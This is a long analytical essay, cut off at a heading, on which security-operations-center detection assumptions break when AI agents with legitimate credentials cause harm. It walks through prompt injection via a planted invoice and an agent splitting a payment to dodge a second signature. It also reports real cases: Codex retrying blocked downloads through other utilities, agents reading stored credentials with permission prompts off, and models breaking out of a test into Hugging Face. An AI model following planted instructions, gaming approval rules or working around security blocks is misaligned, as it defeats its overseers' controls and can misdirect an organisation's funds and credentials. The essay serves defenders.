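# Which assumptions in security operations centers break when the adversary is an authorized agent

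## How a security operations center works, and how an authorized agent becomes its adversary

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers for intruders, along with the tools it uses. The team collects security records, raises alerts about suspicious ones, investigates the alerts and responds to the real ones. Most large organizations run their own SOC or pay another company to do this work.

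SOC methods took shape when the only users of a network were people and programs that did the same few things every time they ran. Organizations are now adding AI agents, which combine a language model with the means to act. An agent can read mail, query databases, run commands and prepare payments, using credentials that the organization issued. Because it already has authorized access, it can do harm without breaking in. Only some of the assumptions behind SOC practice survive that change, and identifying them requires knowing what a SOC does on an ordinary day.

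### From a record to a response

Suppose a clerk in a finance department opens a malicious file that was emailed as an invoice. The file starts a program that searches the laptop for saved passwords and sends them to a server abroad. That night, somebody uses the clerk's password to log in to the supplier database.

Each step leaves a record. The laptop logs that a document viewer started another program, the network equipment logs a connection to an unfamiliar address, and the login service logs the time and location of a login. Security staff use the word "telemetry" for these records of logins, processes, network connections and data access. Detection depends entirely on telemetry, so no later tool can compensate if an act leaves no record or leaves one that looks like many harmless ones.

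Two systems collect most of the telemetry. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each computer that records which programs run and what they touch. It flags suspicious behavior and can block it immediately. Security information and event management (SIEM) is the central system that gathers telemetry from everywhere, including EDR, and runs detection rules across it. These rules can combine records that might not raise an alert separately. For example, a rule can link a strange program on the clerk's laptop in the afternoon with a late login to the supplier database because both involve the same person.

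The simplest rule is a signature, a pattern that identifies a known malicious file, address or command. If another company has already found this program and shared its fingerprint, the signature matches it quickly and is rarely wrong, but it misses the file if the attacker has since altered it. A technique rule detects a method regardless of the tool, so any program that reads the laptop's saved passwords would trigger it. Technique rules stay useful longer because attackers find it harder to give up a method than to alter a file. They also raise more false alarms, since administrators sometimes do the same things for good reasons.

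User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) software learns what is normal for each account or machine, called the baseline, and scores departures from it, so it needs no description of an attack. The clerk's account normally opens perhaps forty supplier records on a weekday, from one city. Opening four hundred at two in the morning would score high, even though the clerk had permission to open every one.

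When a rule fires or a score passes a threshold, an analyst triages the alert, deciding whether it is harmless, needs investigation or needs immediate action. The analyst checks what the program was and what else happened around that time, and may call the clerk to ask about the login. Usually nothing is wrong, because the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, is very low. How much an alert should raise the analyst's suspicion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the signal appears in malicious activity than in legitimate activity.

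The clerk answers that she was asleep, so the SOC moves to containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading. The analyst cuts the laptop off from the network, revokes the clerk's password and open sessions, and blocks the foreign server. The SOC then repairs the damage and searches for other victims. Much of this response depended on the phone call, which worked because a person could say what she had and had not done.

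### Denning's premise

The idea that misuse can be detected because it looks unusual is older than the SOC. James Anderson noted in a 1980 technical report that intruders could be detected by watching for departures from each user's established patterns. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at SRI International, turned this into a general design in "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (*IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, 1987). Her premise was that exploiting a system's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use of the system, so abnormal patterns in the audit records can reveal security violations even when nobody knows in advance which vulnerability an intruder will exploit. Her model keeps a statistical profile of how each user or program normally uses each file, program or device, and reports new records that do not fit. UEBA descends from that design.

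Denning applied the idea to insiders as well as outsiders. One of her examples is a legitimate user who leaks documents, and who might log in at unusual times or send data to a printer he does not normally use. The idea assumes that a culprit's purpose changes his behavior, so someone intent on theft will at some point do something that an honest employee would not. Denning offered this as a hypothesis, and it can fail because misuse may look ordinary or because ordinary work may look odd. Both have always happened with human employees.

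### What an authorized agent is

An authorized agent is an AI system that acts through tools, using credentials and permissions the organization gave it or its user. Tools are software functions that the agent can call, for example to send an email or search a database. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such a system as a language model with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Unlike an ordinary language model, according to the guidance, it can take an underspecified objective, plan for the long term and act without a person approving each step.

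An agent may have its own account or use the account of the employee it works for. An account of its own is a machine identity, meaning an account, key or token that only software uses. If the agent uses the employee's account, the login records may contain nothing that distinguishes its actions from the employee's.

From here on, the example is an invented company whose accounts-payable agent has its own account. The agent reads a mailbox where suppliers send invoices, queries a supplier database for orders and bank details, and drafts payments, which a person in finance releases in a batch each afternoon. It can go wrong in three ways.

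An outsider can plant instructions in material that an agent reads and then follows, which is called prompt injection. For example, someone emails an invoice with a few added lines saying that a large supplier has changed banks and that all pending payments should go to the new account. The agent takes the lines for a legitimate instruction and changes the draft payments to the new account. No intruder has logged in, and the agent has read its mailbox, queried its database and drafted payments, just as it did the day before. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked industry for advice on securing agent systems, it listed hijacking first among the attacks to which they may be susceptible (NIST, 2026).

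An outsider can also steal the agent's credentials and use them without involving the model. For example, a thief finds the agent's access token in a configuration file that a developer left exposed, then uses it from another machine to copy the supplier database and draft payments. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, such theft is easier when organizations leave keys unchanged for long periods, share one key among several agents or protect keys poorly.

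In the third route, the agent pursues its own task by forbidden means, with no outsider involved. Suppose the company scores the accounts-payable agent on how many invoices it clears by Friday. Company policy requires a second signature above $10,000, and the second signatory is on holiday, so the agent drafts two payments of $7,000 to clear a $14,000 invoice. Researchers call this specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate also uses the term, and gives the example of an agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. In a more serious variant, the accounts-payable agent finds a colleague's password in an old email and uses it to approve the invoice itself. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) warns that a carefully scoped agent identity covers only part of an agent's reach, because keys left in files, logs and open sessions let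 it act as somebody else.

The evidence is in a different place in each case. A planted instruction is in the text the agent read. Theft of a token may be visible from where and how the token was used. The split invoice leaves neither trace, and an investigator would find it only by comparing the payments with the policy. The remedies also differ. Replacing the token stops the thief but doesn't remove the poisoned invoice, which is still in the mailbox when the agent restarts.

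Real cases can combine the routes. The directorate's guidance describes an invented scenario in which an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains the use of all the agent's privileges, then modifies contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a party with little power gets a more powerful one to act for it.

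An outside attacker who merely uses AI differs from an authorized agent because he starts with no permission to be anywhere. A model may help him write deceptive emails or find badly protected servers faster and more cheaply than he could by hand, but he still has to get in, and a SOC has many chances to catch him doing so. The same event can fit both descriptions, depending on which organization is looking at it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, to which they were outsiders. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts the case from both organizations' perspectives.

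### Whether an agent is an insider

The established term for harm from someone with authorized access is "insider threat." The phrase usually suggests a resentful employee who copies files before quitting. An agent has no grudge and no buyer for the files, so it might seem to fall outside the term entirely.

Official definitions of insider threat include unintentional harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it as the threat that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. CISA's examples include an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. NIST's glossary entry for *insider threat* uses the same two adverbs. *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), a slide deck from Carnegie Mellon University, which houses the CERT security research group, covers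 people who use their access "either maliciously or unintentionally". McDaniel traces that wording to a 2017 revision.

Until 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Its researchers then reviewed the literature and found that most definitions were based on access and did not mention malice. NPSA revised its definition accordingly, and an insider is now anyone who has, or used to have, authorised access to or knowledge of the organisation's resources.

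CISA and NPSA both define an insider as "any person" with access, and Carnegie Mellon's slides refer to an individual. McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, a company that sells protection against leaked credentials, therefore goes too far in concluding that an agent with trusted access is an insider by the institutions' own definitions. The definitions do establish that lack of malice is no reason to exclude agents. Someone still has to decide whether to include them, and the agencies seem to be moving towards doing so, though they haven't changed the wording. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA, wrote that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat".

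CISA was more cautious in its own insider-threat guide, which it first issued in 2020 and updated in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*, the new material on AI covers people using it to manipulate or deceive. Haber, an outside commentator, raised another possibility in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, which is that agents with broad and persistent permissions can expose data or exceed their intended scope without any human intending it.

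For detection, whether an agent counts as an insider matters less than which kind of insider it resembles. An agent that obeys a planted instruction closely resembles CISA's accidental insider, who opens an infected attachment. The split-invoice case is closer to the agency's negligent insider, who knows the policy and ignores it. The thief with the stolen token is not an insider under any of these definitions, since nobody gave him access. Yet the SIEM receives records under the same account name in all three cases.

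### New risk or inherited risk

Writers on agent security disagree over how much of this is new. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) argues that traditional controls are not enough for autonomous software that improvises and operates with legitimate credentials. Abdo (2026) states his position in his title, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*; he runs identity and network access at Microsoft, which sells products for managing agents. When CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance, it also wrote of "new cybersecurity risks" from agents' autonomy and interconnectedness, and named privilege escalation, emergent behaviors and gaps in accountability.

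The fullest argument on this side is in a post sponsored by the training company QA on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security. According to the post, insider-threat programs assumed a human with a known identity, observable patterns of behavior, clear accountability and definable intent, and agents undermine all of these assumptions. People keep fairly predictable hours, stay within known roles and can explain their actions when asked, whereas agents work around the clock at machine speed and may belong to a chain of agents with no single owner.

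Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, takes the opposite view, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes daily notes for defenders, reached much the same conclusion from the Hugging Face case. In its diary, the center called the techniques mundane and only the autonomy unusual. It said AI does not change the fix, which is to give each account the least access it needs, make credentials expire quickly and monitor machine identities. Even Haber's advice about agents, in SecureWorld's report, is standard identity-security practice.

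Official bodies treat the security of AI agents as partly familiar and partly new. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance calls AI systems fundamentally IT systems and advises organizations to handle them within their existing security frameworks, but it also warns that governance mechanisms for human actors do not always carry over to autonomous agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* cites "unique security challenges" but notes that some of the risks overlap with those of other software.

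The inherited-risk side has much the stronger argument on prevention. If the accounts-payable agent cannot draft a payment to a bank account that a person has not verified, both the planted instruction and the thief's attempt to pay himself fail. A sensible company would have put the same limit on a clerk. The ISACA post also overstates how much has changed. SOCs have long dealt with machine identities that run nightly backups or synchronize databases, and these have never been human, kept office hours or answered an analyst's questions.

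They could do so largely because those accounts are monotonous. A backup job does the same thing every night, so anything else it does stands out. An agent has the hours and speed of a machine, but its behavior varies more like that of a person, who may do the same task differently from one day to the next. This combination makes misuse harder to detect, and would do so even if every permission behind it were decades old. Good limits on access reduce the damage an agent can do, but they do not determine whether the SOC would notice it.

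### Seven assumptions

Written out as claims that could turn out false, the assumptions on which a SOC relies run roughly in the order of its work.

1. Hostile acts look different. A malicious act differs from a permitted one in its file, its command or its method, so that a signature or a technique rule can pick it out. The redirected payment is a poor fit: the agent drafts it with the same tool as every other payment.

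2. Alerts are worth reading. Enough alerts are true, or informative, to repay the time analysts spend on them. Mika Aalto, who heads the security company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are less like needles in haystacks than "needles in boxes of needles", because everybody under observation is an authorized user.

3. Misuse departs from habit. This is Denning's premise as UEBA applies it, account by account: when somebody misuses an account, its activity moves measurably away from its baseline.

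4. Privilege marks the risky actions. Serious harm requires privileged access, meaning permission to change systems, accounts or sensitive data beyond what ordinary users can do, so a SOC that watches privileged accounts most closely is watching the right ones. The accounts-payable agent has no administrator's rights and can still send a month's payments to a criminal, provided the person in finance releases the batch.

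5. An account identifies an actor. Once analysts know which account did something, they know who or what did it, and whom to ask. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the case of several agents that approve payments together, where fragmented logs make it hard to establish which of them caused an error.

6. A confirmed alert leads to containment. When analysts have established that an incident is real, somebody has the authority and the technical means to stop it, and does.

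7. Responders have time. The interval between the first detectable act and serious harm is long enough for people to investigate and intervene. The directorate's guidance warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring.

An assumption may hold for one route to harm and fail for another. Denning assumed that misuse departs from normal behavior. A thief who uses the agent's token from a foreign network at an unusual hour clearly does, but an agent that follows a planted instruction during working hours, from its usual server, may not.

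## Do hostile acts look different from permitted ones? Signatures and technique rules

The assumption that hostile acts look different means that an attacker's act leaves a pattern in the telemetry that a rule can match, and that permitted work rarely leaves the same pattern. Detection needs both, because a rule misses the attacker if there is no pattern to match, and its alerts tell the analyst nothing if everyone's work triggers them.

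A signature works only if the attacker brings something, such as a program or a server address, that somebody has seen before. A technique rule depends less on the attacker's tools, but it is useful only if, in an ordinary week, few employees do what attackers do, such as collecting passwords or installing a program that survives a restart.

Suppose a technique rule against decrypting saved browser passwords fires in a given week on half of the machines that intruders control and on one clean machine in 10,000. Its likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.0001, or 5,000. Then coding agents start automating browsers on 1% of the clean machines and trip the rule each time. The rule catches as many intruders as before, but its ratio falls to about 50. A signature can fail in a different way. If attackers stop bringing files, it catches fewer attackers, though a match is still as convincing as before.

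### What CISA's red teams got past

A red team attacks an organization, with its permission, to find out what the defenders notice. CISA runs such exercises and occasionally publishes the results. These are unusually good evidence because the attackers know what they did and can compare it with what the defenders saw.

A login with the correct password involves no malicious file, so a signature has nothing to match. In 2023, a CISA team entered a large federal agency's network through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email. On an open file share, it then found a file left behind by a former employee, with working passwords for several privileged accounts. The team spent five months inside before telling the SOC, which did not appear to be investigating.

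The team also installed more than seven remote-control programs, each with its own traces on disk and on the network. The defenders identified one and wrote a rule for it. According to CISA (2024), the rule found several similar copies but missed all six of the other control systems. Another of the agency's rules detected only the use of one Windows program that can create background services, but it should have detected the creation of a service by any means. The agency's defenders were used to catching their own internal red teams, whose habits they knew, and an attacker with unfamiliar habits evaded nearly all of their detection.

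A second assessment, at a critical infrastructure organization, comes close to a controlled comparison. After some weeks in the network, the assessment team staged 13 events to provoke a reaction. In one, it put a well-known malicious file on a domain controller, a server that manages logins for the whole network, and the endpoint software removed the file. In another, it used a domain administrator's account to run a standard administration tool on workstations and domain controllers. The organization reported that it did not notice this activity, according to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. Running the tool was at least as dangerous as planting the file, but administrators use that kind of account and that tool every day.

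In one of the other events, the team created new accounts and added them to the group that controls the domain. The organization had a technique rule to alert on this but had left it disabled, so nobody noticed. The team repeated the act once the alert was working, and this time the rule fired.

Signatures were not to blame for everything the defenders missed, because some hostile acts did look different from permitted ones and EDR detected them. At the federal agency, EDR quarantined several of the team's tools, including the original phishing payload, but staff did not review its alerts every day. At the infrastructure organization, EDR stopped a phishing payload and raised an alert that nobody read.

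CISA's newest public assessment, from August 2026, separates the two problems better. The red team used comparable methods against a government organization and a water organization. At the government organization, thousands of false positives hid the real alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Analysts there did examine some alerts the red team had caused, but they marked the activity as a false positive because they could not work out who owned the affected system or what it was for (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*).

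At the water organization, three employees clicked on malicious links. Each payload raised a medium-severity EDR alert, and the SOC isolated the three machines in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The organization then gave the red team a foothold so that testing could continue. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the team then found a service account's password in plain text and used the account's excessive permissions to take over the domain. So a SOC that could stop a malicious program within minutes still lost its domain to somebody using a real account. Its rules later detected a known cloud-mapping tool by the name it sends with its requests, but Paganini writes that the team already had access to the cloud by then.

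Figures from the security company CrowdStrike suggest that real attackers work in much the same way. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) states that 82% of CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 involved no malware, and attributes this to attackers using valid credentials, trusted login systems and approved integrations between cloud services. The share was 51% in 2020, according to the *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026).

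These figures come from CrowdStrike, which sells products for detecting attacks without malware. They cover only intrusions the company detected, so they can't show how many went undetected by everyone. They do show that intrusions without malware can be detected through evidence other than a malicious file.

For signatures, an authorized agent adds little to an old problem. Signatures had little to match when CISA's team logged in with an eight-year-old password, and they may have just as little when the accounts-payable agent obeys a planted instruction or a thief uses the agent's access token.

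### Rules that fire on honest agents

After the federal assessment, CISA advised basing detection mainly on behavior rather than on known files and addresses. That was good advice, and much of the industry was already moving the same way. But technique rules have begun to fire on agents doing legitimate work.

The best evidence is *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the research group at Sophos, which sells EDR. The researchers used seven days of telemetry from customers' Windows computers in June 2026 to examine which rules fired on activity started by AI coding agents. These agents, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Sophos counted unique machines rather than events so that one busy laptop wouldn't dominate the results.

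Some of Sophos' rules block an act, and others silently record it. Among the blocking rules, credential access made up 56.2% of the hits, and execution (running code in ways that attackers favor) made up 28.8%. Another 4.1% came from a feature that stopped agents from running programs with a poor reputation. Sophos examined these cases and found none that appeared malicious.

The silent rules gave a different distribution. Evasion accounted for 38.5% of the hits, command and control (the traffic an attacker uses to control a compromised machine) for 34.0%, and execution for only 11.1%. Sophos explains that agents make network calls, start other programs and write command lines that overlap with what attackers do. Silent rules can be broad because they interrupt nobody. The result for blocking rules is more troubling, because legitimate agents set off rules that a vendor has to trust enough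 to let them stop a customer's work without asking first.

The credential rule that fired most often accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access hits. It detects programs decrypting the passwords and other secrets that a browser has saved. Some of the hits came from a popular add-on that decrypts this data so that a coding agent can operate the browser. Sophos considers this "almost certainly benign" but thinks the rule was right to fire, since it is meant to stop programs from decrypting browser secrets.

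In another case, which looked worse, Claude Code shut down the running browser and started a script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also listed the credentials in Windows' password store. Someone had started the agent with an option that turns off its permission requests. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call.

Agents also caused an old Sophos rule to produce false alarms again. Sophos wrote the rule more than five years ago to catch attackers who disguised their commands by formatting text in a particular way. Agents now format commands similarly for harmless reasons, and Sophos has already adjusted the rule.

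In most of these cases, Sophos inferred from context that the agent was harmless, but the context was not always enough. In one case, Cursor wrote a script into the Windows startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user logs in, and a rule blocked it. The file's name suggested a conversion program, but Sophos could not confirm the intent without the script itself.

Sophos describes the study as a first pass over a short period, and The Hacker News adds that it covers one vendor's customers, not the whole industry. Sophos published shares of hits but no rates, so the 56.2% could come from one in twenty machines with an agent or from one in two thousand. It also did not compare agents with developers who work without them. Without rates or that comparison, nobody can calculate from the study how far the likelihood ratio of any rule has fallen. Seven days of data also cannot establish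 a trend, though Sophos writes that the trend is clear and the shift not yet large.

Other companies' figures are at least consistent with this. In August 2026, CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report Executive Summary* (2026) reported that AI agents trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the human rate, though the ratio alone does not show how many of those leads were harmless. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related SOC alerts rose 685% between February and June, with 94.1% of them classed as noise.

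### Trying another way after a block

In the most instructive case in the Sophos study, OpenAI's Codex was doing a routine task, installing the programming language Python. At 06:47:35 it tried to download the installer from python.org, the official site, using a Windows utility meant for managing certificates. Attackers often misuse that utility to fetch their own programs, so a rule blocked the attempt. A second later the agent tried again with a different save location, and the same rule blocked it. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, which also failed. Three seconds after that, it switched to another Windows utility, meant for background file transfers, and a different rule blocked it.

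An experienced analyst would once have taken this sequence as a sign of an intruder at the keyboard. A conventional script stops or repeats itself when a command fails. Finding another method requires a goal and some understanding of how to reach it, which used to mean a person was involved. A person who kept looking for ways around security software was probably an intruder, since most employees with an honest purpose would give up or call the help desk once it stopped them.

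A coding agent undermines both steps of that reasoning. It has a goal and can improvise, but it is not a person. It may also treat a security block like any other failed command, as an obstacle to finishing its task. Coding agents are useful largely because they try alternatives until something works, and they do so without embarrassment or fatigue. Persistence is still evidence that something on the computer is pursuing a goal, but it is now poor evidence that the goal is hostile.

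"False alarm" is not quite the right term, though, because Codex repeatedly tried to get past a security control. Its task and source were legitimate, but the organization's software had refused its method, and it looked for another. That is a mild version of the accounts-payable agent splitting an invoice to avoid a second signature. The sequence of blocked attempts could have been identical if the download had come from a criminal's server, because the two rules responded only to the agent's method and not to what it was fetching or why.

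The obvious fix is to have the rules consider more context. In its article on the study, The Hacker News recommends narrowing the execution rules by the agent's process, its working folder or the download site's reputation, but leaving the credential rules unchanged. An agent does not need access to every stored password just because its user has it.

An exception based on the download site's reputation at least concerns the act itself. An exception for anything that a known agent starts is much riskier, because an agent following a planted instruction runs as the same process. CISA's team benefited from a similar mistake at the federal agency, where an exception covered everything in a certain software folder. The team could read the list of exceptions and learned from it where its own programs would be safe. If a coding agent had a blanket exception, an attacker would not need to read the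 list and would only have to get the agent to read his text.

### A tunnel on a developer's Mac

Elastic, which sells SIEM and EDR software, published a case from July 2026 in which even a careful reconstruction did not reveal whether anything was wrong. A developer's Mac with Claude Code installed had been producing alerts for three days, mostly about tunnel and VPN programs and about commands that coding agents had started. A tunnel here is a connection that makes a service on a private computer reachable from the internet without changing the firewall.

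The activity became more serious on July 23. In a session where someone had set the agent to ask for permission less often, commands run under Claude Code repeatedly requested a temporary web address at a free tunnel provider until its login page responded. They sent a username and password, then retrieved spending figures. The session also opened a tunnel from the laptop through a second provider. Finally, it installed launch agents, which make macOS start programs automatically. These kept the tunnels running and checked that they were up.

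Several of Elastic's production rules fired, and Elastic describes two ways of reading what they had caught.

| What the rules flagged | If the developer was running his own dashboard | If somebody was misusing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to an address under a suspicious domain, with a password sent to a login page | The agent was testing whether the published dashboard worked | The agent was using a password to enter an exposed service |
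| A connection to a tunnel provider | The developer wanted to reach the dashboard from elsewhere | An outsider wanted a way into the laptop |
| Launch agents installed by an AI tool | The dashboard had to survive a restart | The outsider's access had to survive a restart |
| A search through running programs | The agent was checking that its services were up | The agent was looking for security software |

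Other clues did not help much. The repeated calls to the login page looked like malware checking in with its controller, but also like a developer waiting for his server to start. The Russian in some status messages was weak evidence of who was responsible, though an analyst might read more into it. Reputation services had flagged the tunnel providers, which criminals do use, but developers also use them to show colleagues unfinished websites.

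Elastic concluded that both readings fitted the same telemetry and advised analysts to write down what the evidence could and could not support. Claude Code's instructions or a conversation with the developer might have settled the question. Elastic was working from records of processes, files and network connections, which show what the agent did but not what anyone had asked it to do.

The rules were still useful. Even if the activity was innocent, an agent had exposed an administrative application to the internet and put a password on a command line, where the endpoint software recorded it. Elastic recommends treating such a case as high severity without calling it malware, which seems right because a SOC can close the tunnel before it knows why it was there.

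On the same machine, one alert type covered a command that reads Claude Code's own access token from the Mac's password store and prints it in plain text. The command matches a technique rule for credential theft, but according to Elastic, it is documented, expected behavior of Claude Code.

### The case for technique rules

Supporters of technique rules can reply that noise is a matter of tuning, and that what matters is whether the rules detect a dangerous agent at all. Elastic made a version of this argument after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models took more than 17,000 recorded actions. Working from public accounts, Elastic went through the intrusion stage by stage and listed existing rules designed to detect each kind of behavior.

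Elastic picked out four events that a SOC should continue to flag even when the program responsible is an approved agent:

- A program that processes data or serves web pages starts a command shell or a downloader.
- Something collects passwords, keys or tokens.
- Somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A new program or an AI tool contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

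Elastic calls these outcomes and argues that writing rules about them is better than trusting everything a known tool does. The argument is limited but persuasive. An agent can easily vary its commands thousands of times, but if it needs a credential it doesn't have, it must get one from somewhere. Human intruders had already shown the same behavior, so defenders did not need a new theory of AI to write the rules.

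However, Elastic chose the rules after it knew what had happened, so its mapping is not a test of them. Elastic notes that it does not claim to cover everything the agent tried and that it did not replay Hugging Face's own telemetry. It did replay the intrusion through its alert-correlation product, but with mock data. A test would fix the rules in advance, run them on telemetry that contained both the intrusion and weeks of ordinary agent work, and count the misses and false alarms. Elastic's list supports the claim that the rules could have fired, but it gives no estimate of how often they would have fired on an honest agent. The Sophos results on that question are discouraging.

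Elastic also lists behaviors that revealed the intruder was an AI agent, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. These behaviors would be alarming at an organization with no agents of its own. At one with hundreds of authorized agents, they help an analyst tell software from a person, but they don't show which software is dangerous. Elastic advises using them only as context.

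Hugging Face is also a favorable case for the argument, because the models were outsiders there. They had to break into a server, collect credentials and move between systems, and technique rules could match each step. An authorized agent can skip many of those steps. When the accounts-payable agent follows the planted instruction and changes a supplier's bank details, it doesn't start a shell, collect a password or contact an unfamiliar server. Splitting an invoice in two leaves no such trace either. If the agent searches old emails for a colleague's password, it is seeking a credential it was never given, and a technique rule might catch that if the SOC collects telemetry on what the agent reads. Detecting a thief with the stolen token depends on how he uses it. If he only queries the supplier database and drafts payments, his actions look the same as the agent's.

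The assumption that honest work looks different from hostile acts fails outright. Agents decrypt browser secrets, work around blocks and open tunnels during legitimate tasks, so a rule match separates hostile acts from permitted ones less well than it did. The assumption that hostile acts leave a recognizable mark still holds, but only when an agent has to go outside its ordinary tools to do harm. For signatures, that assumption already failed wherever attackers had valid credentials, and agents have only added more credentials that can be misused.

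## Are the alerts still worth reading? Base rates and false alarms

A technique rule that fires on honest agents still catches as many intruders as before, but analysts have to read more harmless alerts to find them. SOCs assume that enough alerts are true, or at least informative, to be worth reading. Whether that holds depends largely on the base rate of intrusions and the rate of false alarms.

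Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the share of alerts that are real:

share of alerts that are real = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + share of legitimate events × false-alarm rate)

A rule's catch rate is the share of malicious events on which it fires, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate events on which it fires. The likelihood ratio is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, once an alert fires, the odds that the event is malicious equal the odds before the alert multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

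### Axelsson's argument

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of overlooking how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test. Stefan Axelsson illustrates it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick.

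Axelsson then imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affected ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were malicious. Even if a detector flagged every malicious record and only one legitimate record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one legitimate record in a thousand, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and at that rate, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

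He had no experiments on security staff to support that last point, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than missed intrusions do. He expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. AI agents are an extreme case because they produce a lot of activity, some of which matches the rules for detecting attack techniques.

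### The same rule with and without agents

The numbers in this example are illustrative. One event in 100,000 is malicious, and a technique rule catches 90% of malicious events. It fires on 0.1% of legitimate events until the company adopts AI agents, which raise that to 1%. Over 10 million events, the results are:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 100 | 100 |
| Real alerts | 90 | 90 |
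| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 0.9% | about 0.09% |
| Likelihood ratio | 900 | 90 |

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, finding a real one used to take about 19 hours and now takes about 185, even though the rule has not changed. A better catch rate would hardly help, since catching every malicious event would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.09% to 0.1%.

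Real SOCs fell far short of Axelsson's standard before agents arrived. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a measurement by Yang and colleagues at one SOC, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a business reason, and honest agents add more alerts of this kind. SOCs have coped by closing most alerts automatically and narrowing their rules, so the practical question is whether those methods still work when agents cause the alerts.

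### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

The 685% rise in AI-related alerts comes from Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026). Intezer, which sells automated alert triage, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers' SOCs and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) were AI-related. It sorted these by the activity that triggered them. The counts below are calculated from its rounded percentages.

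| Category | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity that set off a rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Genuine exposure: unsafe use without a compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |

Much of the noise came from rules that predate AI agents. At several customers, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application set off an alert titled "Ransomware Operations detected". At one customer, a single rule about a Windows program for unpacking files produced 55% of the alerts that Intezer's platform judged critical. A developer's coding agent had triggered the rule while setting up its working environment. Among the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of AI-related alerts were benign.

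In one exposure, an agent that needed a single access token copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file. In another, an agent opened a tunnel from a user's computer to the public internet. The most common problem was agents running with their permission requests turned off, which was also the largest source of false positives. So an alert can give the SOC information it needs even when there was no attack. An analyst would have to read about 5,000 of these alerts to find one attack, but only about 17 to find either an attack or an exposure.

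Intezer's platform escalated only 5.4% of the AI-related alerts to a human analyst. It suppressed 81.7%, closing them without showing them to anyone, and flagged the rest for follow-up. It rated only 79.8% benign, so it must have suppressed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, that it had rated suspicious or malicious. Intezer does not explain why, or say how many of the genuine exposures reached a person.

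The study contains two growth figures for different periods. The 685% rise, nearly eightfold, ran from February to June 2026, when reporting was stable across regions. Intezer also writes that AI-related alerts grew 18-fold in six months, without naming the months. The two figures are compatible, since both work out at between 60% and 70% a month, but the 685% is safer because any six-month period has to include some time outside the stable window.

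Even that one is hard to interpret. Intezer describes the 685% once as growth in the share of all alerts and once as growth in their number. It also took on new customers during the study, which would raise the number even if nobody used agents more.

Agents account for only 0.43% of alerts, so they cannot yet have had much effect on the value of an average alert. The assumption that alerts are worth reading has weakened mainly for particular rules on computers that run coding agents, where an alert from those rules is now poor evidence of an attack.

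### What zero attacks can show

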